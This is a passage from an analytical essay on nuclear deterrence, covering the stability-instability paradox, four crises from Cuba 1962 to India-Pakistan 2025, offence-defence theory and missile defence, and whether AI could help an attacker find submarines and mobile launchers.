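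That result is only weak evidence against deterrence. In *No paradox here*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) counted 13,813 pairs of non-nuclear states between 1954 and 2010, but only 44 pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons. Most of the non-nuclear pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, would hardly fight under any circumstances, so they make a world without the bomb look very peaceful. In an article about their own study, Bell and Miller (2013) also conceded that nuclear weapons may still deter wars of conquest, which are the wars a floor has to prevent.

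Bell and Miller found that nuclear states got into more low-level conflicts with non-nuclear ones, apparently because they had acquired wider interests and new enemies. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* (2023) reanalysed their data with methods that account for differences between pairs of states, and found that this effect wasn't robust. The robust result was that other states were less likely to start military disputes with a nuclear state. This is encouraging for small nuclear powers, but the analysis compared states that have nuclear weapons with states that have none, so it can't show whether 50 warheads protect a state as well as 5,000.

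Vipin Narang's *What Does It Take to Deter?* (2013) is more useful for that because it leaves out the superpowers. Narang sorted the regional nuclear powers by how they arranged their forces.

- A **catalytic** posture uses a small and often ambiguous arsenal to frighten a powerful friend into stepping in. South Africa had one.
- **Assured retaliation** promises to answer a nuclear attack, as China and India do.
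- **Asymmetric escalation** threatens to use nuclear weapons first if a conventional attack goes too far, as France and Pakistan do.

Using data on military disputes, Narang found that only asymmetric escalation, the threat to use nuclear weapons early in a conventional war, reliably deterred conventional attacks. If he is right, minimum deterrence in its narrowest form protects a state from nuclear attack, but the state must rely on its army to defend its borders. To deter conventional attacks with a small arsenal, it has to make the threat of early use believable, perhaps by sending weapons to the front and letting commanders there fire them. Those measures make accidents and unauthorised use more likely.

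But only two countries in his data, France and Pakistan, had this posture. France had no hostile neighbour and was under American protection, so the result depends heavily on Pakistan.

### The stability-instability paradox

India and Pakistan are also the usual example of the stability-instability paradox, Glenn Snyder's argument that safety from total war can make smaller wars more likely. If both sides have a secure second strike and it would be irrational for either to start a nuclear war, an aggressor may decide that a border raid has practically no chance of leading to one, and so is worth launching even for a small gain.

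*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a formal model that supports Snyder. In the model, conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons, because nobody wants to start a fight that could set off such a strike. Jervis was unconvinced by Snyder's paradox because a challenger can never be sure a small war will stay under control.

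In another version of the argument, a 2015 model by the political scientist Robert Powell, small wars happen because escalation is likely enough to restrain the stronger side, rather than because it is unlikely, as in Snyder's version. Suppose the weaker state cares more about the dispute, as Pakistan arguably does about Kashmir. If a large war would probably turn nuclear, the stronger state won't dare to use its whole army, so the weaker state can make a small attack without facing the crushing reply it would once have expected.

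Bailo and Goldsmith tried to test the paradox on three pairs of rivals: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. Nobody can observe these pairs without nuclear weapons, so Bailo and Goldsmith built an artificial version of each for comparison. For India and Pakistan, they used a weighted mixture of other pairs of states whose record of conflict had been similar up to 1990, when by their dating Pakistan became a nuclear power. They then compared the real pair with the artificial one in later years.

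India and Pakistan fought more than their artificial counterpart, as the paradox predicts. China and India did not, nor did North Korea and the United States. Wars are so rare that these artificial counterparts can only be rough, and North Korea had been nuclear for just a few years when the data ended. Still, one case out of three is poor support for a general law. In a later essay, *Ignore the Paradox*, Bailo and Goldsmith called the evidence "very flimsy".

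Earlier studies may have measured the wrong kind of conflict. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added a measure of indirect conflict to the existing data and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. During the Cold War, the superpowers armed opposing sides in Angola and Afghanistan, but their own armies never fought a war against each other. If Atwell and Logan are right, nuclear weapons may have moved some of the violence to other countries.

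### Four crises

The statistics can't show what a small force contributed to a particular outcome. Looking at individual crises helps, although the evidence about what leaders were thinking is often thin.

| Crisis | Weaker side | Warheads, weaker side | Warheads, stronger side | What the stronger side didn't do | What the weaker side suffered or gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Soviet Union | about 3,300 | over 25,000 | Invade Cuba | Its missiles in Cuba |
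| Sino-Soviet border, 1969 | China | about 50 | over 10,000 | Bomb China's nuclear sites | Border clashes, and talks under threat |
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistan | 24 to 90 | 0 to 90 | Cross the line dividing Kashmir | The heights it had seized |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Pakistan | about 170 | about 180 | Invade by land | Strikes on its air bases |

(These are all outside estimates. Pakistan counts as the weaker side because of its conventional forces, and it may have had the larger nuclear arsenal in 1999.)

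During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300, by Robert McNamara's later count. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba partly to make up for this gap and partly to protect a communist ally. When American spy planes found the missiles, President Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb them and then invade, but said they could destroy at best 90% of the known missiles. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead.

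Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kroenig reasonably counts this as an American victory. But the United States also had far stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean, so it might have won with a much smaller nuclear lead. McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and four other former officials wrote in 1982 that nuclear superiority hadn't been a critical factor. They were arguing against a new American build-up at the time, so their recollection warrants some caution.

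The Soviet Union kept its independence and its ally and gave up a deployment a few weeks old, which fits the idea of a floor. However, Soviet leaders evidently didn't think their arsenal was enough, because they spent the following decade building up to parity. Their long-range force in 1962 was small and exposed, far from the secure second strike that minimum deterrence requires.

**The Sino-Soviet border, 1969.** China was far weaker than the Soviet Union but started the fighting. On 2 March its troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. China's leaders feared an attack enough to leave Beijing in October, and the two governments opened border talks that month.

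The Soviet Union got the talks it wanted by threatening war, but little else. Higgins and colleagues think the outcome is better described as a stalemate than a Soviet victory, because the settlement let Chinese troops stay on Zhenbao and Mao Zedong had arguably achieved the domestic goals for which he had started the clash.

China's 50 warheads may have added to Soviet caution, since nobody could guarantee that an attack would destroy them all, but they probably don't explain it alone. China had no missile that could reach Moscow, and its few weapons were vulnerable to a surprise attack. Soviet planners also had to consider a land war against some 800 million people, and the United States had signaled that it would object to an attack. The crisis fits Snyder's paradox poorly, because China attacked without the secure retaliation that is supposed to make small attacks safe.

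In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain positions near Kargil, above an important Indian road. India drove them back with infantry, artillery and aircraft. In July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed under American pressure to withdraw the remaining soldiers. Over a thousand people died, enough to meet the usual definition of a war.

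India's nuclear weapons hadn't prevented the incursion, and its government ordered its forces to stay on their own side of the line even though crossing it would have made the fighting easier. Scholars disagree about why, as Bailo and Goldsmith recount. Paul Kapur quotes V. P. Malik, then India's army chief, who said political leaders wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly doubts this, because the public was angry, an election was coming and the government had few qualms about using force. He infers that India feared Pakistan's arsenal. Bailo and Goldsmith don't think the available evidence can settle the question.

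If Ganguly is right, Kargil strongly supports Powell's version of the paradox. Pakistan's bomb limited India's response, which made the raid less dangerous for Pakistan. But this protection was of limited use, because India could still retake its own territory and Pakistan gained nothing.

**India and Pakistan, May 2025.** On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites it described as militant bases, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan shot down some Indian aircraft in the air battle that followed, and both sides then used drones and missiles. On 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one near the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi. A ceasefire began the same day.

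This is a problem for Narang's result, because Pakistan had arranged its forces to deter a conventional attack and India attacked anyway. The best defence of the result is that Pakistan's threat was always meant to deter a ground invasion, and neither army invaded. In 1971, before either country had nuclear weapons, the Indian army helped split Pakistan and create Bangladesh. Nothing on that scale has happened since. Pakistan's arsenal may well protect it from being broken up again but do much less to protect it from being bombed. But India may also have had no wish to occupy any part of a country of about 250 million people.

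Park is more pessimistic, arguing in *Nuclear Opportunism* that conflicts in 2025 showed nuclear weapons encouraging the aggressive use of limited conventional force. India's retaliation against Pakistan gives this some support. India sent soldiers on a short raid across the Line of Control in Kashmir in 2016, bombed one site inside Pakistan proper in 2019, and fought Pakistan for four days in 2025. Each crisis that ended without nuclear use may have made further escalation look safer. The model in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* produces a similar pattern, with fewer but possibly more aggressive conflicts in the nuclear era.

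Michael Cohen argues that this sort of instability doesn't last, because a frightening crisis teaches leaders to be careful. His example is President Pervez Musharraf, who may have moderated Pakistan's policy after a ten-month confrontation with India in 2002. It seems that either this caution later faded or India's leaders learned a different lesson.

Cuba and the Ussuri were the only cases in which one side had a large lead in warheads. The stronger side didn't use that lead to take territory or replace a government in either case, and the weaker side made some concessions in both. The two South Asian cases show that near-equality in warheads doesn't stop smaller attacks either, so building more warheads would give Pakistan and India little protection from such attacks.

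### Was it luck?

Perhaps nuclear states have been lucky. Early on 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack on the United States because someone had fed a training exercise into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars that detect real launches and found none.

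No such incident has led to war, but this is limited evidence of how small the risk has been. Suppose the chance of nuclear war has been 1% in every year since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one would be 46%. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, it would be 93%. So we can't tell from the absence of nuclear war which figure is nearer the truth, although a yearly risk of 4% looks unlikely, since it would have left only a 4% chance of getting this far. Bennett compares the problem with estimating the risk of other rare disasters, such as nuclear power plant accidents.

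Defenders of deterrence can reply that the 1979 alarm shows the precautions working. One system failed, people checked it against others, and nobody fired. Fear of nuclear war also led governments to build those checks and Kennedy to choose a blockade over an invasion, so the restraint wasn't all luck. But Kennedy didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an American landing, so one of the greatest dangers he faced played no part in his caution.

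The argument from luck applies to large arsenals as well as small ones. At the time of the 1979 false alarm, the United States and the Soviet Union each had more than 20,000 warheads, and matching each other hadn't made either of them safe from a mistake. Whether a government can safely wait before responding matters more than the size of its arsenal. A country with submarines hidden at sea could have waited to learn whether the attack on the display was real, while one with 20 missiles in silos would have had to decide within minutes whether to fire them or risk losing them.

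## What does it mean for defence to be cheaper than attack?

A government that sees an attack on its screens can safely wait if the attack would probably fail, or if its own forces could still retaliate afterwards. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) tried to explain why waiting is safe in some periods and reckless in others. His answer became the core of offence-defence theory, which holds that the danger of war depends heavily on how hard it is to attack compared with defending.

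Jervis asked whether attack or defence has the advantage in a given period, and whether a state's neighbours can tell from its forces which of the two it is preparing for. The possible answers to these two questions combine to give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbours can't tell** | The most dangerous world. A state that only wants safety has to arm like an aggressor and may have to strike first. Europe's leaders thought they lived here before 1914. | States still alarm each other, but each can make itself safe without outspending its rival. Most of history looks like this. |
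| **Neighbours can tell** | States can arm without alarming anyone, and an aggressor gives warning by building weapons for attack. The attack may still succeed. | The safest world. Europe's weapons had actually put it here before 1914. |

Europe appears twice because its leaders misjudged their own weapons. They remembered Bismarck's quick victories and expected whoever moved first to win, but trenches and machine guns had given defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if they had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. A state with strong enough defences to be safe can therefore still go to war because it doesn't know they are strong enough.

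It is often hard to tell offensive and defensive forces apart. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Egypt used anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its army when it attacked Israel in 1973. Jervis agreed that nobody could draw a clean line, but thought that some things were clearly one or the other. A fort can't cross a border, and Russia's broad railway gauge made it harder for any army, including Russia's own, to supply an advance across the frontier. The advocates of defensive defence were looking for weapons with similar limits.

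### The price of an attack

"Defence has the advantage" can mean that a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack, or that an army does better by waiting to be attacked than by attacking first. Jervis discussed both. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance by cost alone, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

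Call this ratio *R*. If the attacker has *A* units of force and the defender has *D*, the defender holds as long as

*D* ≥ *A* / *R*

With *R* = 3, a defender with 10 units holds against 30 but falls to 31. Real wars have no such exact threshold, but the formula shows what the defender is relying on. Van Evera thinks conquest is almost never easier than defence, so when historians call a period "offence dominant", they usually mean *R* was lower than normal, though possibly still above one.

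A high *R* also limits arms races. Suppose that *R* is 3 and that each side's forces can attack as well as defend. If one side adds 30 units, the other can restore its safety by adding 10. The first side then needs only about 3 more to offset those 10, the next reply is about 1, and the race soon stops. If *R* were a half, 30 new units would require 60 in reply, then 120, and the race would continue until one side ran out of money.

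Japan tried to maintain such a ratio between the wars. In 1922 it agreed to keep its navy to three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify most of its Pacific islands. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". In 1930 Japan asked for 70% of the American number of heavy cruisers instead of 60%, and its spokesman said the lower figure would allow America to attack. American naval officers agreed that it would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters. On the Japanese estimate, *R* was about 1.4. By that estimate Japan could be safe without parity, but it could count on having seven cruisers for every ten American ones only because a treaty limited the American fleet.

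### A share of the rival's power, or a fixed amount

If *R* is constant, the floor for a state that relies on denial is *F(s)* = *s*/*R*. With *R* = 3, the state needs 10 units against a rival with 30, 100 against a rival with 300, and 1,000 against a rival with 3,000. Making defence cheaper reduces the share the weaker side needs, but the amount it needs still grows in proportion to what the rival has. Punishment can do better, because *F(s)* stays flat for as long as the rival can't find the launchers or stop the warheads.

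This comparison is an inference from the definitions, not Jervis's own argument, and it can fail for both punishment and denial. Punishment loses its fixed floor if the rival can overcome it by building more weapons, as it can overcome silos by adding warheads. Denial may have a fixed floor if only a limited number of attackers can reach the defenders at once. Jervis noted that an army must cross a large river or a mountain range a few men at a time, while the defender can use everyone he can bring up to the barrier. If a pass admits a hundred soldiers at a time, an attacker who already has thousands would use additional soldiers mainly to replace the dead.

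It may seem odd to group nuclear weapons with forts and mountain passes, since nobody can defend a city against a large missile attack. Jervis called this "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence", because the attacker would lose its own cities in return. He gave four reasons why the result is equivalent to a world in which defence has the advantage:

- Security is cheap. In the 1970s the United States spent less than 1% of its national income on deterring a direct attack on itself.
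- Both sides can have a second strike at the same time.
- If one side spends heavily on a first-strike capability, the other can cancel the effort by spending much less on protecting its retaliatory force.
- Neither side gains by striking first in a crisis.

In this calculation, a nuclear state is defending its ability to retaliate. A submarine counts as cheap defence because hiding one costs less than finding it. A shield over a city counts as a weapon of attack because a state whose people were safe behind it could threaten others without fearing retaliation. Jervis therefore wrote that in this setting "offensive weapons are those that provide defense". He also classed good anti-submarine equipment as offensive.

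### What one more interceptor is worth

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel one unit of the other side's spending on a particular weapon. For missile defence, a simple formula gives a sense of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, apply it to missiles fired at a warship, but it works roughly for warheads aimed at a city. If *A* warheads face *I* interceptors, shared equally among them, and each interceptor has a chance *P* of hitting, the expected number that get through is

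*A* × (1 − *P*)^(*I*/*A*)

Suppose that *P* is 80% and a small state has 20 surviving warheads.

| Warheads | Interceptors | Interceptors per warhead | Expected to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 80 | 4 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 80 | 2 | 1.6 |

Doubling the interceptors almost eliminates the threat. If the retaliating state then doubles its warheads by adding 20, its threat becomes stronger than it was at the start, so fewer than 20 would have been enough to offset the 40 new interceptors. If a warhead and an interceptor cost the same, the retaliating state spends less than 50 cents for each dollar its rival spends. Decoys would shift the ratio further in its favour.

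That ratio favours the small state, but it doesn't give it a fixed floor. Each time the rival adds interceptors, the small state has to add something in response, so its floor is again a share, this time of the rival's defences. A rival with ten times the budget can also afford to spend two or more times as much as the small state on each round.

American officials nevertheless made the cost ratio a test for President Reagan's missile shield. In 1985 his arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, said that the defences would have to be effective, able to survive an attack and "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that an extra piece of defence had to cost less than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. He presented these as common-sense guidelines (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). A Soviet source claimed that effective countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2% as much as the shield. The Heritage Foundation's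 *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) replied that they would cost more, and probably work less well, than critics alleged. Each side had an interest in its own estimate, and neither could check it against a working system.

Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, questions whether the decision to build a defence should depend on marginal cost. He has a point when a rich country faces a small arsenal, since it might reasonably pay three dollars to stop each dollar's worth of warheads if the alternative is losing a city. This doesn't help the small state, because its rival can build a shield even if the shield fails Nitze's test.

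### A treaty to keep cities exposed

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty dealt with this problem by limiting missile defences. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to defend their national territory against long-range missiles. Each could have one site around its capital and another around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow. The United States kept the one among its silos in North Dakota, but had shut it down by 1975 because it had little military use by itself.

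Jervis observed that some arms controllers favoured interceptors around missile fields, because they protect the means of retaliation, but opposed them around cities, because there they protect people from retaliation. The treaty's other rules made it hard to turn a small permitted system into a national one. It banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outwards. It also forbade either side to provide "a base" for a nationwide defence. The State Department took this to cover building suitable radars, even if they officially had another purpose.

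Even if countermeasures were much cheaper than shields, the superpowers had reason to want a treaty, because one side's defences could lead the other to add warheads. The National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* describes how this happened. In the 1960s Robert McNamara wanted to be certain that American missiles could get through the defences going up around Moscow. Decoys might not fool the radars, so he preferred to put several warheads on each missile and aim each warhead at a different target. The National Academies conclude that the decision to develop these missiles was largely a response to Moscow's interceptors.

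The new missiles were the cheapest way to overwhelm a shield, but accurate ones could also attack silos, which made the other side's retaliatory force less safe. When one missile carries several warheads, a state that fires first may destroy more missiles than it uses. Jervis feared that if both sides relied on such missiles in silos, they would recreate his most dangerous world, in which each has a strong reason to shoot first.

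The treaty came too late to prevent this. Both countries put several warheads on their missiles and worked on hitting silos during the 1970s. In the earlier formula, the treaty protected *q*, the share of warheads that would get through, but did not directly protect *a*, the share that would survive an attack. Still, it capped the number of interceptors at 100. That many hardly mattered to a superpower with thousands of warheads but mattered a lot to Britain, whose engineers at least knew how many they had to beat.

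A floor that depends on a treaty lasts only as long as the treaty. Either party to the ABM Treaty could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left the following June. The United States could therefore end the cap on missile defences without the consent of the smaller nuclear states, which had benefited most from it.

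### Can anyone measure the balance?

The argument about denial so far assumes that *R* exists and that someone can estimate it. The Cato Institute notes that scholars became confused about how to measure the balance and even about its central variables. Jervis had already had the same difficulty. After the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, analysts thought that $20,000 missiles had made half-million-dollar tanks a poor investment. Further study cast doubt on this, and five years after the war Jervis wouldn't give a verdict.

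The political scientist Keir Lieber went further, concluding that technologies such as railways and tanks had much less effect on who won, and on whether leaders chose war, than the theory predicts. Stephen Biddle, who studies how armies fight, argued that results depend mainly on how each side uses its forces. For more than three years of the First World War, hardly any attack on the Western Front broke through. In March 1918 German troops broke through with much the same weapons, by moving in small groups, using cover and coordinating closely with their artillery. If Biddle is right, a state can't work out *R* from the weapons alone, because it also depends on how well both armies are trained and led.

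Glaser and Kaufmann measure the balance on the assumption that both sides use their forces as well as they can. This keeps the definition workable, since a badly led army that loses a strong position doesn't prove that the position was weak. The assumption is less useful to a government deciding how much to spend, which has to plan for the army it actually has and should probably assume that the enemy's army will be better led than it was last time.

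The war in Ukraine supports both camps. In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through a thinly held part of the Russian line near Kharkiv and retook thousands of square kilometres within weeks. The next summer, now with Western tanks, they attacked in the south, where Russian troops had laid deep minefields and dug several lines of trenches, and they gained very little. The defenders' preparation explains the difference better than any new weapon does, which is roughly how Biddle read the war in 2023.

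Drones then made attacking harder still. Small ones costing a few hundred dollars could destroy armoured vehicles worth millions, and drones were likely to spot anything that moved near the front. Russia was on the offensive for most of 2024 and 2025 but took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory each year. At the start of 2026, after almost four years of war, it held about a fifth of the country.

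But drones also made it cheaper to do damage at a distance. Russia attacked Ukrainian cities with long-range drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Some of the missiles Ukraine used to stop them cost many times more, so Ukraine began to build cheap interceptor drones. Drones therefore favoured the defender in the fight for land and, for a while, the attacker in the fight over power stations. This suggests that Garfinkel and Dafoe are right to speak of *an* offence-defence balance, for a particular aim and form of conflict.

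We also can't infer a value of *R* by comparing the sizes of countries at war. Russia's economy was about nine times the size of Ukraine's before the invasion, but dozens of countries gave Ukraine weapons and money, and Russia held back part of its forces. The war shows that a smaller state can deny a larger one most of what it wants if other countries add to the smaller state's resources. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda similarly think drones could help Taiwan defend itself against China, provided that Taiwan can buy them at a reasonable cost, keep producing them and change how its forces fight.

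### When both sides keep adding more

Even if armies could be measured perfectly, *R* might change as they grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that an attacker who needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million won't necessarily need exactly $6 million to beat one who has spent $2 million.

In a simple example, an attacker could try to cross a border at ten places. It has to outnumber the defenders two to one at the place it chooses, and no more than one unit of troops can usefully fight there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly.

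When each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every crossing. The attacker puts its whole unit at one crossing and breaks through with 0.8 of a unit left. When each side has two units, the attacker gets 1.2 units through in total. With four units each, it gets only 0.8 through, and with five, none. The defender then has half a unit at every crossing, and the attacker has room to bring at most twice that to any one of them. Growth on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, while the defender still has weak places, and helps the defender once those are gone. Something like this happened near Kharkiv, where the Russian line had gaps, and in the south, where it didn't.

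Once the defender in this example has five units, it holds against an attacker with five units or five thousand. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't discuss floors of power, but their model contains one based on denial. This floor exists only if there is a limit on how much force can attack one place at a time, and it weakens if the attacker can send wave after wave, which the model leaves out. They think missile defence probably never reaches the point where extra attackers make no difference, because interceptors would interfere with each other long before they filled the sky, though swarms of defensive drones that can hover and coordinate might reach it.

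Their other example is software. Suppose a program contains 100 undiscovered flaws that would let an intruder in. An attacker and a defender search for them independently and equally hard, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender hasn't.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
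| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more ways in. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. Better automated tools, including AI, would help both sides find more flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that to favour attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. If the tools lead both sides to the same flaws, the defender does better throughout.

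A defender that finds all 100 flaws is safe from an attacker of any size, at least from this kind of attack. If it finds only 90, an attacker that finds 10 will have one usable flaw on average, and an attacker that finds all 100 will have 10. Even one may be enough. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear plant, used four. The table assumes that nobody adds new code, but real programs change all the time, so the defender reaches the bottom row only if it can find flaws faster than its programmers create them.

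## Could AI help find and destroy a small retaliatory force?

The attacker and the defender searched equally well in the software example, but one side may have much better AI in the search for hidden nuclear weapons. A country far ahead in AI might therefore be able to find a rival's launchers and remove its nuclear floor without building more warheads.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that there are three ways to take away a rival's ability to retaliate. An attacker can destroy all the rival's weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), cut its leaders off from their forces, or shoot down whatever they fire back. AI could help most directly with finding weapons and cutting communications, because both depend more on information than on manufacturing.

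### How safe were hidden weapons before AI?

During the Cold War, most analysts thought that a missile on a submarine or a truck was practically impossible to target. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that these analysts had badly underestimated American intelligence.

Experts had made the same mistake before. In the 1950s, strategists at RAND, including Albert Wohlstetter, believed the United States didn't know where many Soviet air bases were. But American officials had questioned more than 300,000 people who returned from the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and spy planes had photographed many of the bases. Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who knew the secret intelligence, complained in 1960 that his colleagues looked like "babes in the woods" to Air Force audiences. He called the Soviet bombers "sitting ducks"; they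 took six to eight hours to load.

At sea, the US Navy listened for Soviet submarines with a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS. Sound slows down as the water gets colder with depth, until the rising pressure speeds it up again. Sound waves bend towards the layer where they travel slowest, so a submarine's noise can travel hundreds of miles within that layer. SOSUS gave only a rough position, which American submarines and aircraft used to narrow their search. Soviet submarines heading for the Atlantic also had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where American submarines could wait for them. Some American crews followed a Soviet missile submarine for its entire patrol, and in 1970 alone at least three American submarines collided with the boat they were following.

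Long and Green took no position on whether an American first strike would have worked. A strike must destroy the weapons as well as find them, and in the 1960s the Soviet Union hardened its silos and learned to launch missiles within minutes during a crisis. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised their research but expected critics to object to their frequent use of "likely" and "could have" when describing American capabilities. The evidence on submarines still shows that a fleet can look invulnerable to outside experts while an enemy is following it.

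Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that computers had made nuclear forces easier to destroy by making weapons more accurate and improving sensors. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of their article for policymakers, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. If each shot is independent, it would take about 24 of the older warheads to match one of the newer ones.

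Lieber and Press concluded that a plausible attack could eliminate even 200 silos. Suppose the attacker aims three warheads at each silo, and each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying it. The attack uses 600 warheads and leaves 0.2 silos on average, but there is an 18% chance that at least one survives. Even this very accurate attack would be a serious gamble, though the attacker's odds would be far better than in 1985.

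*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) used a simplified model to estimate how well China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. It found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" in each case. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, took this to mean that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. China relies on the attacker's uncertainty about whether a first strike would destroy all of its nuclear weapons.

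A few weapons may not create enough uncertainty to deter an adversary. Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, pointed out that China's few bombs hadn't prevented the Soviet nuclear threat of 1969. By his account, the superpowers didn't believe in Chinese retaliation until the mid-1970s, when China had deployed a new medium-range missile, and China's own leaders weren't confident in their deterrent until the mid-1980s, about twenty years after the country's first test.

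### Submarines

AI might help a navy recognise a submarine from signals too faint for any one sensor to confirm. Navies can listen for submarines and measure how their steel hulls disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and radar satellites might detect the slight wake that a submerged boat leaves on the surface. A machine-learning system could combine these signals from thousands of sensors, and underwater drones could then follow up the most promising ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a US Navy project called Task Force Ocean, which set out to collect ocean data and train algorithms to outperform people at tracking.

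The main obstacle to finding submarines is seawater, which blocks radar and nearly all radio. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and it gets distorted on the way. Submarines are also becoming quieter while shipping makes the oceans noisier. Better software can get more out of a recording, but it can't detect a submarine whose sound never reached the microphone.

Suppose a drone can detect a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away. Each drone would cover about 300 square kilometres, so watching a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would take more than 30,000 drones. If AI tripled the detection range, the number would fall to about 3,500, which a rich country might afford. But submarine designers can reverse the gain by making the submarines quieter. The drones also need enough power to stay at sea for months, and a way to report what they find without being detected. Horowitz thinks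 that watching even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known narrow waters, would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI.

The defender can also interfere with the search by jamming the sensors, sabotaging those in waters it controls, or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. It can also keep its submarines close to home and protect them with its own sensors, as the Soviet Union did once its missiles could reach the United States from home waters. The Soviet submarines still weren't completely safe there, because in the 1980s the US Navy planned to go after them. The aim was to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war, according to *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005).

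Winter-Levy recommends a study of such moves and countermoves by the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. This is reassuring about the submarines already at sea, but a new one may serve for 30 years or more, so a government ordering one today must plan further ahead than anyone can forecast with much confidence.

### Mobile launchers

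Missile trucks are easier for AI to find than submarines. Satellites can photograph them, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives programmers plenty of training pictures. The United States collects more satellite images than its analysts can study. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Long wrote that machine learning already does much of the first sorting of these images. The American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles during the Gulf War of 1991, but it lacked today's radar satellites and drones, as well as software that could search their pictures as they came in.

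An old sighting of a mobile launcher isn't much use, because the launcher can drive away. Suppose it travels at 40 kilometres an hour and one warhead wrecks any launcher within three kilometres. The attacker has to destroy everything within a circle that grows until the warheads arrive.

| Time from sighting to explosion | Distance the launcher could have gone | Warheads needed to cover the area |
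|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 40 km | about 180 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | about 44 |
| 10 minutes | 7 km | about 5 |

(Real launchers mostly stay on roads, so the attacker could leave out part of the circle.)

AI can move an attacker down this table by cutting the time needed to analyse an image and choose a target. It can't shorten a missile's flight, which takes about half an hour between the United States and China. To reach the bottom row, the attacker needs missiles close by or a way to redirect them in flight. The defender can move back up the table by driving its launchers faster, since doubling their speed quadruples the area they could be in.

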